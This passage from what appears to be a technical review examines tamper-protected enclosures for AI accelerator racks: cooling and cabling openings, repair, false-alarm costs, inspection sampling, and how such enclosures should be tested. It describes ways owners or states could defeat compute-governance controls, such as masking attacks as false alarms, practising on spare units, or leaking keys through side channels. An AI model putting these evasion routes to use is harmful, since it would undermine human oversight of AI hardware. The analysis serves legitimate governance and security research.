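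Five hundred square covers would also have about 140 m of joints between them. Larger sheets would reduce this length, but a rack needs some joints, especially around doors. IBM's older modules avoid most of the problem by wrapping one flexible sheet around the electronics. The published tests drilled through individual covers, so they don't measure how well a joint between two covers resists attack.

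Monitoring is easier to scale. Reading 500 covers one after another would take 19 seconds at 38 milliseconds each, so the rack would need many measuring circuits working in parallel. At 0.6 W per cover, they would draw about 300 W, which is little compared with the rack's 240 kW. Power becomes a problem when the rack is disconnected from outside power. Keeping the alarm on during a two-day delivery would take about 14 kWh, or roughly 140 large laptop batteries. A cover that derives its key from the mesh could stay off in transit, but it would detect tampering only when it was next turned on.

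Cost may not rule out a mesh of this size. Petrie and Aarne guess that extra hardware becomes a significant burden when it adds about 1–2% to costs, or 5% if regulations require it. For a $7.8 million rack, 1–2% is $78,000 to $156,000, or about $160 to $310 for each piece of mesh the size of a published cover. This budget also has to cover the rest of the protection, including the openings in the wall.

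### Getting the heat out

The 4770 has no opening for cooling, so its heat passes through the module wall to the air outside. This works for 23 W, but Götte and Scheuermann estimated a limit of only about 30 W for a processor under 5 mm of thermally conductive resin.

A thinner barrier could go between the accelerator and its cold plate, the metal block through which the coolant flows. The temperature difference across such a layer is

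ΔT = P × t / (k × A)

where P is the heat in watts, t is the thickness of the layer, k is its thermal conductivity and A is its area. Suppose the layer is 0.25 mm thick, like the cover in the drilling tests, and conducts heat about as well as a typical plastic, at 0.25 watts per metre per degree. If 2,300 W flows through 50 cm² of it, the difference is 460 °C. The copper in a mesh would reduce this somewhat, but the accelerator would still overheat.

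Petrie and Aarne say that a barrier between a chip package and its cold plate must be very thin and conduct heat very well. There is little room for compromise on either, because Nvidia already uses liquid metal there in Rubin and plates the surfaces with gold to prevent corrosion, as Chu and colleagues describe.

The alternative is to put the cold plate inside the enclosure as well, so that coolant has to cross the wall. The flow in litres per second is

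V = P / (4.2 × ΔT)

where P is the heat in kilowatts and ΔT is how much the coolant warms up. The 4.2 is the heat capacity of water in kilojoules per litre per degree. Lenovo's figures for the GB300 rack imply that coolant entering at 45 °C warms by about 10 °C. At the same rise, 240 kW requires 5.7 litres a second, or about 340 a minute. If the coolant moves at 2 metres a second, each pipe has to be about 6 cm wide, or 200 times the width of the 0.3 mm hole that a good mesh is sure to detect.

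Data centres prefer warm coolant because it often lets them do without chillers, but it requires wider pipes. Warm coolant can absorb less heat before it gets too hot, so more of it has to flow through the rack. The GB300 rack needs 59 litres a minute if the coolant enters at 25 °C, and 177 litres a minute if it enters at 45 °C.

Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to protect the pipes. One is a porous barrier that could let liquid through while blocking tools. The other is to circulate the coolant inside the enclosure in a closed loop, which would pass its heat to a second loop through a heat exchanger at the wall. Thin metal would separate the two liquids, leaving no open path into the enclosure.

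Heat exchangers of this kind are already standard in data centres, though they usually stand outside the rack. GIGABYTE specifies one with a capacity of 1,800 kW and a temperature difference of 4 °C between the loops. If an exchanger in the rack wall performed as well, the outside coolant would have to arrive at 41 °C to supply the accelerators at 45 °C. That 4 °C penalty is modest, but the enclosure would then contain pumps that can fail and liquid that can leak. An attacker might also cut through the thin metal of the exchanger, so the exchanger would need its own sensors, perhaps a pressure gauge on the inner loop.

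Air cooling needs larger openings. According to one Lenovo page, the GB300 rack gives off 18 kW to air, slightly more than the 10% of total heat given in Lenovo's guide. Removing 18 kW takes about one cubic metre of air per second if the air warms by 15 °C. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne propose a metal-coated foam with no straight path through it. The enclosure would monitor the foam's shape by radio.

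Nobody seems to have tested such a foam. The existing radio prototypes were least sensitive within a few centimetres of the walls, which is where the foam would be. Dust collecting in the foam might also block the airflow, or change the radio readings and cause false alarms.

The newest racks may not need the foam, since Vera Rubin trays are fully liquid-cooled and have no fans. The lack of fans should also help radio sensing inside the tray, because fans caused many of the false alarms in the desktop tests, although moving coolant might affect it too. However, Supermicro's *Secure AI* still lists an eight-accelerator Blackwell server in both air-cooled and liquid-cooled versions.

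### Cables through the wall

The 4770 exchanges data through a single connector on the edge of the card. Each Vera Rubin tray has eight network ports of 800 gigabits per second and two of 400. Eighteen trays therefore have 180 ports, which can carry 16.2 terabytes per second in each direction. This agrees with Nvidia's total of 32.4 terabytes per second for both directions combined.

The enclosure has to stop tools at these openings, and encryption has to protect the data that travels through the cables. How much the hardware must encrypt depends on where the wall is. If the wall surrounds the whole rack, only traffic to the rest of the data centre crosses it. If it surrounds a single tray, traffic on NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between the accelerators in a rack, also crosses it. Nvidia lists 3 terabytes per second of NVLink capacity for each accelerator, almost seven times the accelerator's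 share of the outside network's capacity.

Petrie and Aarne estimated that on the H100, an older accelerator, encrypting all NVLink traffic would take the equivalent of about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting the slower connection to the wider network would take about 0.5%. Dedicated circuits could do the work more efficiently. Because Vera Rubin already encrypts the connections within the rack, a smaller boundary may now add little encryption work.

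The enclosure also has to let power in. A copper bar inside the rack supplies the trays at 54 volts and up to 5,000 amperes, or 270 kW. A power supply filter like those in HSMs would have to handle about 10 kW per tray instead of 23 W.

Service connections are easier to overlook. Each Vera Rubin tray has two USB ports and a management port on the front. The attack on Entrust's HSM appliance used a USB port. A designer could keep these ports inside the enclosure, but technicians use them to diagnose faults.

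### Where to draw the boundary

Petrie and Aarne consider boundaries around anything from a single chip to an entire data centre. Smaller enclosures expose less surface and each hold fewer accelerators, but they must fit more closely around the manufacturer's hardware.

| Boundary | Accelerators behind one wall | Surface | Repair | Speed of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | Smallest | Discard the chip | Slowest, because the chip's maker has to redesign it |
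| Board | 2 in Vera Rubin | Small | Replace the board | Slow, as the wall must fit the board and its cold plate |
| Tray | 4 | 0.8 m² | Replace the tray | Faster, because trays have standard dimensions |
| Rack | 72 | 9.7 m² | Open the wall or leave failed parts in place | Faster still, with few changes to the trays |
| Data hall | Thousands | Walls, floor and roof | Normal repairs by people inside | Fastest, but staff are inside the boundary |

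With a chip-sized boundary, protection can start early in the supply chain. An attacker would probably need advanced equipment, such as a focused ion beam machine, to tamper with circuits on the chip. But Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with new built-in hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace existing ones in frontier AI development, counted from when the manufacturer starts work.

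Outside companies also have little freedom to modify the boards. According to Chu and colleagues, Nvidia lets customers change only the front-end network, power delivery and management modules in a Vera Rubin tray. An outside company could build a box around the tray or the rack, but would need Nvidia's help to enclose a board.

Some of Nvidia's changes make smaller enclosures easier to build. A single cold plate now covers the whole main board, which carries two accelerators and a processor. The factory attaches the plate before the board goes into the tray. The board also plugs into fixed connectors instead of loose cables, which were a major source of faults when workers assembled the previous generation. An enclosure designer would therefore know where every opening has to be.

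The processor's memory now sits in sockets so that technicians can replace it. This change may also help attackers, because sockets make it easier to fit a device like the one in TEE.fail. Nobody seems to have tried this attack on Vera Rubin, and its memory encryption might prevent it.

The tray looks like the most practical unit for a complete enclosure in this generation. It has no fans, technicians can swap it in one piece, and a fault or false alarm affects only four accelerators. The drawback is the total surface area, which is about twice that of the rack. The 18 server trays total about 14 m², and the nine switch trays that connect the accelerators would add another 7 m² if they needed protection too.

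Boundaries can also be nested. Petrie and Aarne note that a large outer enclosure would make it harder to bring tools close to a protected chip. The outer wall might then only need to delay intruders or leave evidence of entry, which would make it easier to include doors and allow repairs.

### Repairs inside a sealed wall

Owners of a certified HSM normally replace the whole card when it fails, but AI racks depend on repair. The covers on Lenovo's GB300 trays open without tools, and Lenovo recommends keeping spare trays on site equal to 2% of the order. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia designed the new rack with hot-swappable trays, which technicians can replace while the rest of the rack runs. Health checks, which took a server offline for hours in the first version, now run during normal work.

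Nobody seems to have published failure rates for Vera Rubin racks in use, so the table shows three assumed rates. The 2% of spare trays is not a failure rate, because the owner restocks the spares as they are used. The table treats failures as independent and covers only accelerators, so it leaves out additional faults in processors, switches, power supplies and pumps. The last column assumes that nobody opens the rack for four years. This is a reasonable working life, since Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a generation stays useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears.

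| Accelerators that fail each year | Replacements per rack each year | Chance of a year with no failure in the rack | Accelerators lost after four years without repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 | 48% | 3 of 72 |
| 5% | 3.6 | 2.5% | 13 of 72 |
| 10% | 7.2 | 0.05% | 25 of 72 |

Even if only 1% of accelerators failed each year, about half of the racks would have a failed accelerator within a year. At 5%, an owner who replaced failed accelerators promptly would have to open each rack every three or four months.

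The alternative is to install more accelerators than the work requires and leave failed ones in place, much as solid-state drives contain spare memory. Nvidia does this on a smaller scale in the rack's processors, which have 91 cores but use only 88. According to Petrie and Aarne, spare capacity suits the NVL72 because its accelerators communicate through central switches. In the grid layout of Google's TPUs, a failed chip also disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

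At a 5% failure rate, the 13 accelerators lost over four years would cost $715,000 at Morgan Stanley's price, or about 9% of the rack's price. This alone exceeds the 5% that Petrie and Aarne would consider a significant burden even under regulation. At a 1% failure rate, the three lost accelerators would cost about 2% of the rack's price. Accelerators in ordinary racks fail too, but the owner can replace them under warranty instead of buying spares in advance.

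A third option is to let authorised technicians open the enclosure, as the radio prototypes allow. But a dishonest technician could fit a device before recording the new reference measurement, and the device would then register as part of the enclosure's normal contents. Tray-sized enclosures reduce this risk, because technicians can remove a failed tray without opening its enclosure.

### What a false alarm would cost

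Petrie and Aarne list "infrequent false positives" among their design goals but do not specify a rate. If each enclosure averaged one false alarm per 1,000 years of operation, and each alarm permanently disabled everything inside, an owner with 100,000 accelerators in separate enclosures would lose about 100 a year.

In racks of 72, the same accelerators would need about 1,389 enclosures, which would have about 1.4 false alarms a year. Each false alarm would disable 72 accelerators, so the average loss would again be 100 accelerators a year, but the owner would also lose the processors, switches and memory in the rack. At $7.8 million per rack, the average annual loss would be about $10.8 million, compared with $5.5 million for 100 separate accelerators.

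These accelerator losses are equal only if a rack's wall causes no more false alarms than a small enclosure's. With a mesh this seems unlikely, because each extra square metre adds tracks, joints and connections that can fail. The table compares a constant false-alarm rate per enclosure with a rate that grows in proportion to surface area. The baseline is an accelerator between two 140 mm covers.

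| Enclosure | Number needed | Accelerators lost a year, same rate for every enclosure | Accelerators lost a year, rate proportional to surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single accelerator | 100,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Tray of 4 | 25,000 | 100 | About 2,000 |
| Rack of 72 | 1,389 | 100 | About 25,000 |

In the worst case, the owner would lose a quarter of the accelerators every year. To bring the annual loss back to 100, the rack's mesh would have to cause about 250 times fewer false alarms per square metre than the small covers. The true rate probably lies between the two columns, since some causes, such as a flat battery or a software fault, don't depend on surface area.

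Human error is another cause of losses that laboratory tests may miss. IBM warns that incorrectly removing the 4765's batteries triggers the tamper sensors and destroys the device's keys. If technicians serviced the batteries of 100,000 enclosures once each and made a mistake in one job out of 1,000, they would cause another 100 losses.

Confirming the assumed rate would also take a large trial. To show with 95% confidence that an enclosure has fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 years, a manufacturer would have to run about 3,000 enclosures for a year without a false alarm. This is feasible for single accelerators but would cost more than $23 billion with complete Vera Rubin racks. The manufacturer would therefore have to test the walls around cheaper equipment that produces similar heat and vibration.

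A false alarm would do much less damage if it erased the keys without destroying the hardware. The owner would lose some work, have the enclosure checked, and then load new keys. Erasing the keys is enough to protect against thieves who want model weights, but not against an owner who wants to use the accelerators without restrictions.

### Attackers that the certificates left out

The older guidance for Level 4 envelopes excluded attackers with the resources of a government agency. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* says protection for AI hardware may have to withstand such attackers. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but find it hard to estimate how much each additional device would cost a state to open. For controls that cover many accelerators, this cost matters more than whether a state can open one.

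Certification also assumes that attackers have few specimens. Under the guidance for FIPS 140-1, testers of seals and closed cases could practise on fewer than ten specimens, and in ENISA's scoring system the points for samples stop rising after ten. A thief with 10,000 accelerators in separate enclosures could destroy 100 while learning and still have 99% left. Practising on larger enclosures is more expensive, since a failed attempt on a full rack could destroy $7.8 million of hardware. But an attacker might be able to practise on an empty enclosure or a rack of failed accelerators.

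An owner trying to escape controls on AI accelerators is harder to defend against than a thief, because the owner has unlimited time and controls the power, the coolant and the room temperature. The tests for Level 3 and 4 modules cover extreme temperatures and voltages, but not an operator who gradually adjusts real cooling equipment while watching how thousands of enclosures respond.

Such an owner could also pass off failed attacks as false alarms. If 100,000 accelerators normally have 100 false alarms a year, an owner who ruins 20 more while practicing attacks would report 120. Chance alone would produce a total that high in about 3% of years, so it would be suspicious but would not prove an attack. An inspector would have to examine the disabled units, and could tell a drilled mesh from a faulty one only if the enclosure's tamper response had not destroyed the evidence.

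## Proposed enclosures for AI hardware and how they could be tested

Nobody seems to have published an attack test of an enclosure built for AI accelerators. The proposals differ on what the enclosure's wall should do and how much of the protection should come from guards and inspectors instead.

### The flexHEG design

Petrie and Aarne's design, flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), combines a guarantee processor, which checks an accelerator's work against agreed rules, with a secure enclosure that keeps the owner from reaching the processor or the accelerator. In the more robust version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor. The processor encrypts outgoing data so that only approved accelerators can read it, and it can detect how a cluster divides up its work. It could also repeat a small sample of the calculations. Petrie and Aarne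 suggest making the processor fast enough to check one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip.

If the work follows the rules, the processor signs a certificate, so the owner can prove compliance without showing anyone the model. The rules can change later only if enough of the designated parties, such as several governments, sign the update. All of this depends on the enclosure, because an owner who extracted the processor's key could sign false certificates, and one who reached its wiring could feed it false data.

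Petrie and Aarne consider three kinds of wall. A tamper-evident one would be the quickest to build because it probably needs neither a battery nor a way to disable the accelerator. It could use seals and round-the-clock cameras, as nuclear inspectors do. They accept that someone could defeat a single seal, but think it would be hard to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without being noticed. Much of the protection would have to come from the cameras, since Johnston's team needed a median of only 43 seconds to defeat a seal.

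A tamper-responsive wall needs sensors that are always on, ideally several that can trigger the response independently. If the response only erases keys, someone could put a modified accelerator back into service. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal, and that staff investigate any accelerator that stops sending it.

A wall with a PUF needs no battery, but it has other weaknesses. Deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks without a separate alarm. The key also has to pass through ordinary circuits, where an attacker might read it unless reaching those circuits destroys the PUF. Losing the key disables an accelerator only if the key protects something the accelerator needs, such as its firmware. An attacker who obtained one unencrypted copy of the firmware, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, could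 use it to make every disabled accelerator work again.

The choice of wall depends on who the attacker is and how many devices they need. The table follows Petrie and Aarne's four scenarios.

| Use | Likely attacker | Devices the attacker needs | Suitable wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | A company cheating in secret, with a few trusted employees | A small, well-chosen share | Tamper-evident |
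| Checking a treaty | A state cheating in secret, perhaps with hundreds of specialists | Many | Tamper-evident, with inspections |
| Enforcing a treaty | A state breaking it openly, perhaps with thousands of specialists | Thousands or millions | Tamper-responsive, with permanent disablement |
| Protecting model weights | Outside thieves or a rogue employee | Possibly one | Tamper-responsive, with erasure of keys |

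A state that helps to design or manufacture the enclosure could also build in a weakness that only it knows about. Petrie and Aarne also worry that a state could use a hidden flaw in flexHEG to sabotage another country's accelerators. The power to disable hardware permanently makes this risk more serious.

### The planned enclosure project

Petrie and Aarne outline a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million. The first of its four projects is a tamper-evident enclosure that could be fitted to existing data centres within one to three years. They estimate that adapting known methods would take 2 to 10 person-years. They give tamper resistance a lower priority because they expect companies to develop it anyway to protect model weights.

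The project would begin by studying how data centres guard and repair their hardware. Engineers would then test the most promising seals, locks and cameras in realistic conditions, along with rules to prevent anyone from disguising tampering as maintenance. Petrie and Aarne would ideally have an outside team attack the complete design.

The goal of the plan, published in April 2025, was to have flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. A month before 2027, no test results for such an enclosure seem to be public. An existing flexHEG prototype mentioned in the plan measures power use, but this provides evidence only about monitoring an accelerator, not about keeping an attacker out.

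### TamperSec and destruction as a response

At least one company, TamperSec, says it is building enclosures for AI hardware. In a job advertisement on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h writes that its product prevents nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips. The aim is to stop attackers from stealing weights or switching off controls built into the chip. The advertisement is for an engineer to design and prototype the sensor layers and conductive traces, so the product was probably still in development. TamperSec does not seem to have published any test results, so its claim only describes what it intends to achieve.

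Other engineers have worked on how hardware responds to tampering rather than on the enclosure wall. A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) covered trials of physically destroying a GPU when a sensor detects tampering. The speakers said their approach was practical and ready to deploy, and suggested that it could also protect chips in transit. However, there seem to be no independent figures on how reliably it makes a chip unusable or its secrets unreadable.

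A failed attack is expensive if it destroys the accelerator rather than erasing its keys, because the owner cannot restore the accelerator afterwards. If half of the attempts to remove the controls from a tray of four accelerators destroy the tray, the owner loses one tray for every tray freed. If nine attempts in ten fail, the owner loses nine trays for each success, or about $2.1 million of chips at the Morgan Stanley price of $230,000 per tray. A company would have little reason to try. A state that urgently wanted unrestricted accelerators might accept losing half of its stock, though probably not nine-tenths.

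### Tamper evidence and inspections

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that AI hardware needs tamper evidence of the kind used in nuclear safeguards, rather than a physical barrier that nobody can defeat. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of declared nuclear material and checks them with inspections, cameras and environmental samples. It cannot remotely shut down a country's reactors, but its checks are meant to make cheating likely to be detected.

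According to the paper, companies would mostly attack firmware and software, which existing protections can address. Well-funded criminals could attack some devices physically. A state could edit the circuits of individual chips, but the paper describes doing this to thousands of them as economically implausible. It describes a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture as the more serious threat from states, because one backdoor would affect every chip produced.

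This is a good argument for not demanding perfect security, but nobody has measured how the cost of a physical attack falls as it is repeated. Petrie and Aarne think that a state that found a weakness could develop a systematic process for disabling the controls on many accelerators.

The nuclear comparison also has limits. An inventory can reveal that uranium has been diverted, but it would not reveal the theft of model weights, because copying leaves the originals in place. The comparison works better for large-scale misuse of accelerators, which takes time and occupies hardware that inspectors can count.

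The paper rates physical inspection as deployable now, whereas flexHEG still requires research and development. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight treaty proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors and five include tamper-proof cameras, but only four include on-chip verification mechanisms.

### Guarded halls with cheap enclosures

Cankaya proposes a way to verify AI computing without relying on the accelerator or its enclosure for trust in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation. Devices on the cables between groups of accelerators and the outside world would record a hash, or digital fingerprint, of all the data that passes. The inspecting side would later pick some hashes at random, and the owner would have to supply the matching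 data to a sealed-off computer room in the same facility. Computers there would rerun the work to check that the owner described it truthfully.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips, because each has its own computers in the room and nothing leaves it until their results match. Cankaya doubts that rival states could ever agree on a shared trusted chip. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades working on electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

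Cankaya supports using seals and PUFs as extra protection but never relies on them alone. He thinks full assurance against a highly capable attacker is unlikely soon, "if ever", partly because nobody knows everything such an attacker can do. An attacker can also rehearse on a replica and use only methods that work there. Guards and cameras make this harder because the attacker must get past both them and the enclosure on every attempt.

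A hidden radio link or an extra optical fibre could bypass the monitored cables. To prevent this, MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes a sheet-metal enclosure with doors around each group of eight Blackwell racks. Cables, coolant and air would pass through conduits with at least two right-angle bends. Transmitters inside would produce radio noise to drown out hidden signals, sensors would detect such signals, and the power lines would have filters. A tempered glass plate under each rack would shatter if someone drilled up through the floor.

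This enclosure limits how much data can escape. The greatest possible rate for a hidden signal is

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the width of the frequency band and S/N is the strength of the signal divided by that of the noise. To keep a 1 GHz band below 1,000 bits per second, the signal has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. MIRI notes that some existing shielded enclosures reduce radio signals by a factor of ten billion over much of the relevant range, though it would be hard to match this with openings for power, air and cables.

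Allowing a small leak makes the design much cheaper. At 5,000 bits per second, copying a 70-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take more than three years, but a 256-bit key would leak in about a twentieth of a second. The design would therefore offer little protection against a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights and needed only the key.

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. That would be well below the 1–2% at which Petrie and Aarne consider the cost to start being a significant burden. But the estimate leaves out guards and inspections, which may cost more than the parts, and it comes from a three-week study that didn't build a prototype. MIRI recommends building a prototype and attacking it before anyone relies on the design.

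The radio shielding would be easier to test than a mesh. An inspector can switch on a transmitter inside the enclosure and measure the signal outside. This damages nothing, so inspectors could test every enclosure and repeat the test after each repair.

This approach assumes that the owner wants to avoid getting caught. If a state expelled the inspectors and took over the hall, the sheet-metal enclosure would not stop it from using the accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten treat cutting the power to a facility as a reliable last resort, but this works only while someone loyal to the agreement controls the power supply. A government that expects an agreement to break down would want the accelerators to stop working by themselves.

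### Walls that have to stop a state

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that chips that operate only while they hold a valid licence may need protection even against attacks by states. That protection would have to meet a much higher standard than tamper evidence, because the attacker may not care about leaving traces.

People who want to protect model weights have set a similarly high standard. In a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. It covers attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most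 capable states.

The SL5 Task Force is turning this level into a standard. It works with more than 50 participants, including AI companies, chip suppliers and data centre operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Thiergart wrote in *Security* in May 2025 that the goal was to give American AI companies the option of deploying SL5 within three years.

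The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues covers both the room and the hardware. Its requirements for buildings start from ICD 705, the American rules for rooms where people handle classified information. *Security Architecture*, the part of the draft on hardware, calls for accelerators with tamper protection, encrypted links and memory that the host computer cannot read. MIRI points out that the standard also requires X-ray and material analysis of components, which could reveal parts added before delivery.

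A requirement for tamper protection does not by itself specify how small a hole the wall must detect or how long it must resist attack, and a laboratory needs both to test an enclosure. FIPS 140-3 Level 4 could be a starting point, but someone would have to define a harder test that covers attacks by states, and probably keep some of its results secret.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argues that companies could now use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running models. These would use one-way data links, fixed software and strict limits on physical access. They would be less convenient to use, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. The proposal would protect weights from outsiders and insiders, so it does not resolve how to restrain an owner who controls the building.

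No single standard has prevailed yet. The agenda for a July workshop held by NIST (2026) listed separate talks on SL5, on a RAND standard for Security Level 3, and on a framework from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards.

### What random inspections can catch

The case for tamper evidence depends on how likely inspectors are to find a violation. If a share p of the enclosures has been tampered with, inspectors check n at random, and they recognise tampering with probability d, the chance of finding at least one case is approximately

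P = 1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ

MIRI gives the simpler version, in which inspectors recognise every tampered enclosure they check, so d is 1. Suppose an owner has tampered with 100 of 10,000 enclosures and inspectors check 300. If they never miss tampering in the enclosures they check, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered enclosure. If they recognise only half of the tampered enclosures they check, the chance falls to 78%, and they would have to check about 600 enclosures to get back to 95%.

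| Enclosures tampered with, out of 10,000 | Inspectors recognise every case | They recognise half | They recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 26% | 14% | 3% |
| 100 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Sampling therefore suits rules about bulk use, such as a limit on training large models, because a serious violation needs many accelerators. It does not protect weights that a thief could copy from one machine. Inspectors would have a 3% chance of checking that machine's enclosure, and the thief would already have the copy by then. Protecting weights requires an alarm that erases the keys during the attack.

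According to Cankaya, deterrence requires the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty to exceed the expected gain. If the chance of detection is 95%, a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough, but if it is 3%, the penalty has to be more than 33 times the gain.

The formula also assumes that the inspectors have a complete list of enclosures and that the owner cannot predict which ones they will choose. Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner could keep a few tampered devices out of the sample by reporting them as lost. Undeclared accelerators would also be missing from the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Most of the other 4.5 million probably have legitimate owners, but inspectors cannot use enclosures to detect misuse of chips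 they don't know about.

False accusations are another problem. If inspectors wrongly suspect 1% of intact enclosures, checking 300 at a site with no tampering will produce about three suspicious findings on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. The results would look much like those from a site with 100 tampered enclosures. Cankaya warns that an agreement could collapse if one side treated every fault as cheating, but that cheats could blame malfunctions if it never did. He wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate a suspicious finding.

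More thorough inspections reduce these errors but cost more. MIRI proposes taking some racks apart completely, and doing this to a sample of ten could destroy hardware worth tens of millions of dollars. Even if inspectors found every hidden device in the racks they sampled, a sample of ten would give them a 95% chance of detection only if at least 26% of all the racks contained hidden devices.

### What an AI-specific test should report

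A useful test would give the cost of the first defeat separately from the cost of each repeat, instead of combining them in a single score. If finding the attack costs F, each attempt costs c and a share s of attempts succeeds, defeating N enclosures costs about

F + N × c / s

To measure c and s, a second team could follow the first team's instructions on 20 fresh specimens. Suppose each attempt takes 40 hours and 10 of the 20 succeed. The average is 80 hours per success, but with so few specimens the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 27% to 73%, which corresponds to between 55 and 147 hours per success. The report should give this range, along with the equipment used and the value of the hardware destroyed in failed attempts.

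The laboratory should also report error bars for detection rates, and should measure the rates separately for each kind of attack and each part of the wall, because a good average could hide a weak joint or coolant inlet. Demonstrating a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 attempts without a miss, so testing ten combinations of attack and location would take about 3,000.

The laboratory should count false alarms at the same sensitivity setting used to measure detection. Otherwise, a manufacturer could measure detection at a sensitive setting and false alarms at a tolerant one. Even if 1,000 enclosures ran for a year with only one false alarm, the true rate could be anywhere from one every 180 years per enclosure to one every 40,000 years.

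Tests of tamper-evident walls have to include the inspectors. They could examine 50 tampered and 50 intact enclosures without knowing which were which, and the report would give both the tampered units they missed and the intact units they wrongly suspected. If they recognised 25 of the 50 tampered units, their true detection rate could be between about 36% and 64%. In the example with 100 tampered enclosures and 300 inspections, the 78% overall chance of detection would then become a range of roughly 66% to 86%.

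The attackers should be independent of the manufacturer and earn nothing extra if the enclosure passes. They should also have the design documents and plenty of specimens, because a state may have helped to build the enclosure and can practise on copies. For a treaty, each side could appoint its own team. The teams could keep their methods secret and still publish the time, cost and success rate of their attacks, which a buyer or government needs to compare designs.

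Finally, the enclosure has to work for as long as the hardware stays in use, perhaps four years beside coolant at 45 °C. Laboratories can speed up some kinds of ageing with heat. A common estimate of how much faster a material ages is

A = exp[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

where T₁ and T₂ are the normal and test temperatures in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the energy needed to start the chemical change. With E at 0.7 electronvolts, heating the wall to 85 °C speeds up ageing about 17 times, so four years take 12 weeks. With E at 0.5 electronvolts, the same four years take 27 weeks. The laboratory would therefore have to measure E for the actual resin and mesh, or the test might end too early.

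The specimens also need repeated heating and cooling, because constant heat does not reproduce the expansion and contraction that occur whenever accelerators switch between idling and full load. The teams should then attack the aged enclosures and count their false alarms, since an old wall may miss more holes and raise more false alarms than a new one.
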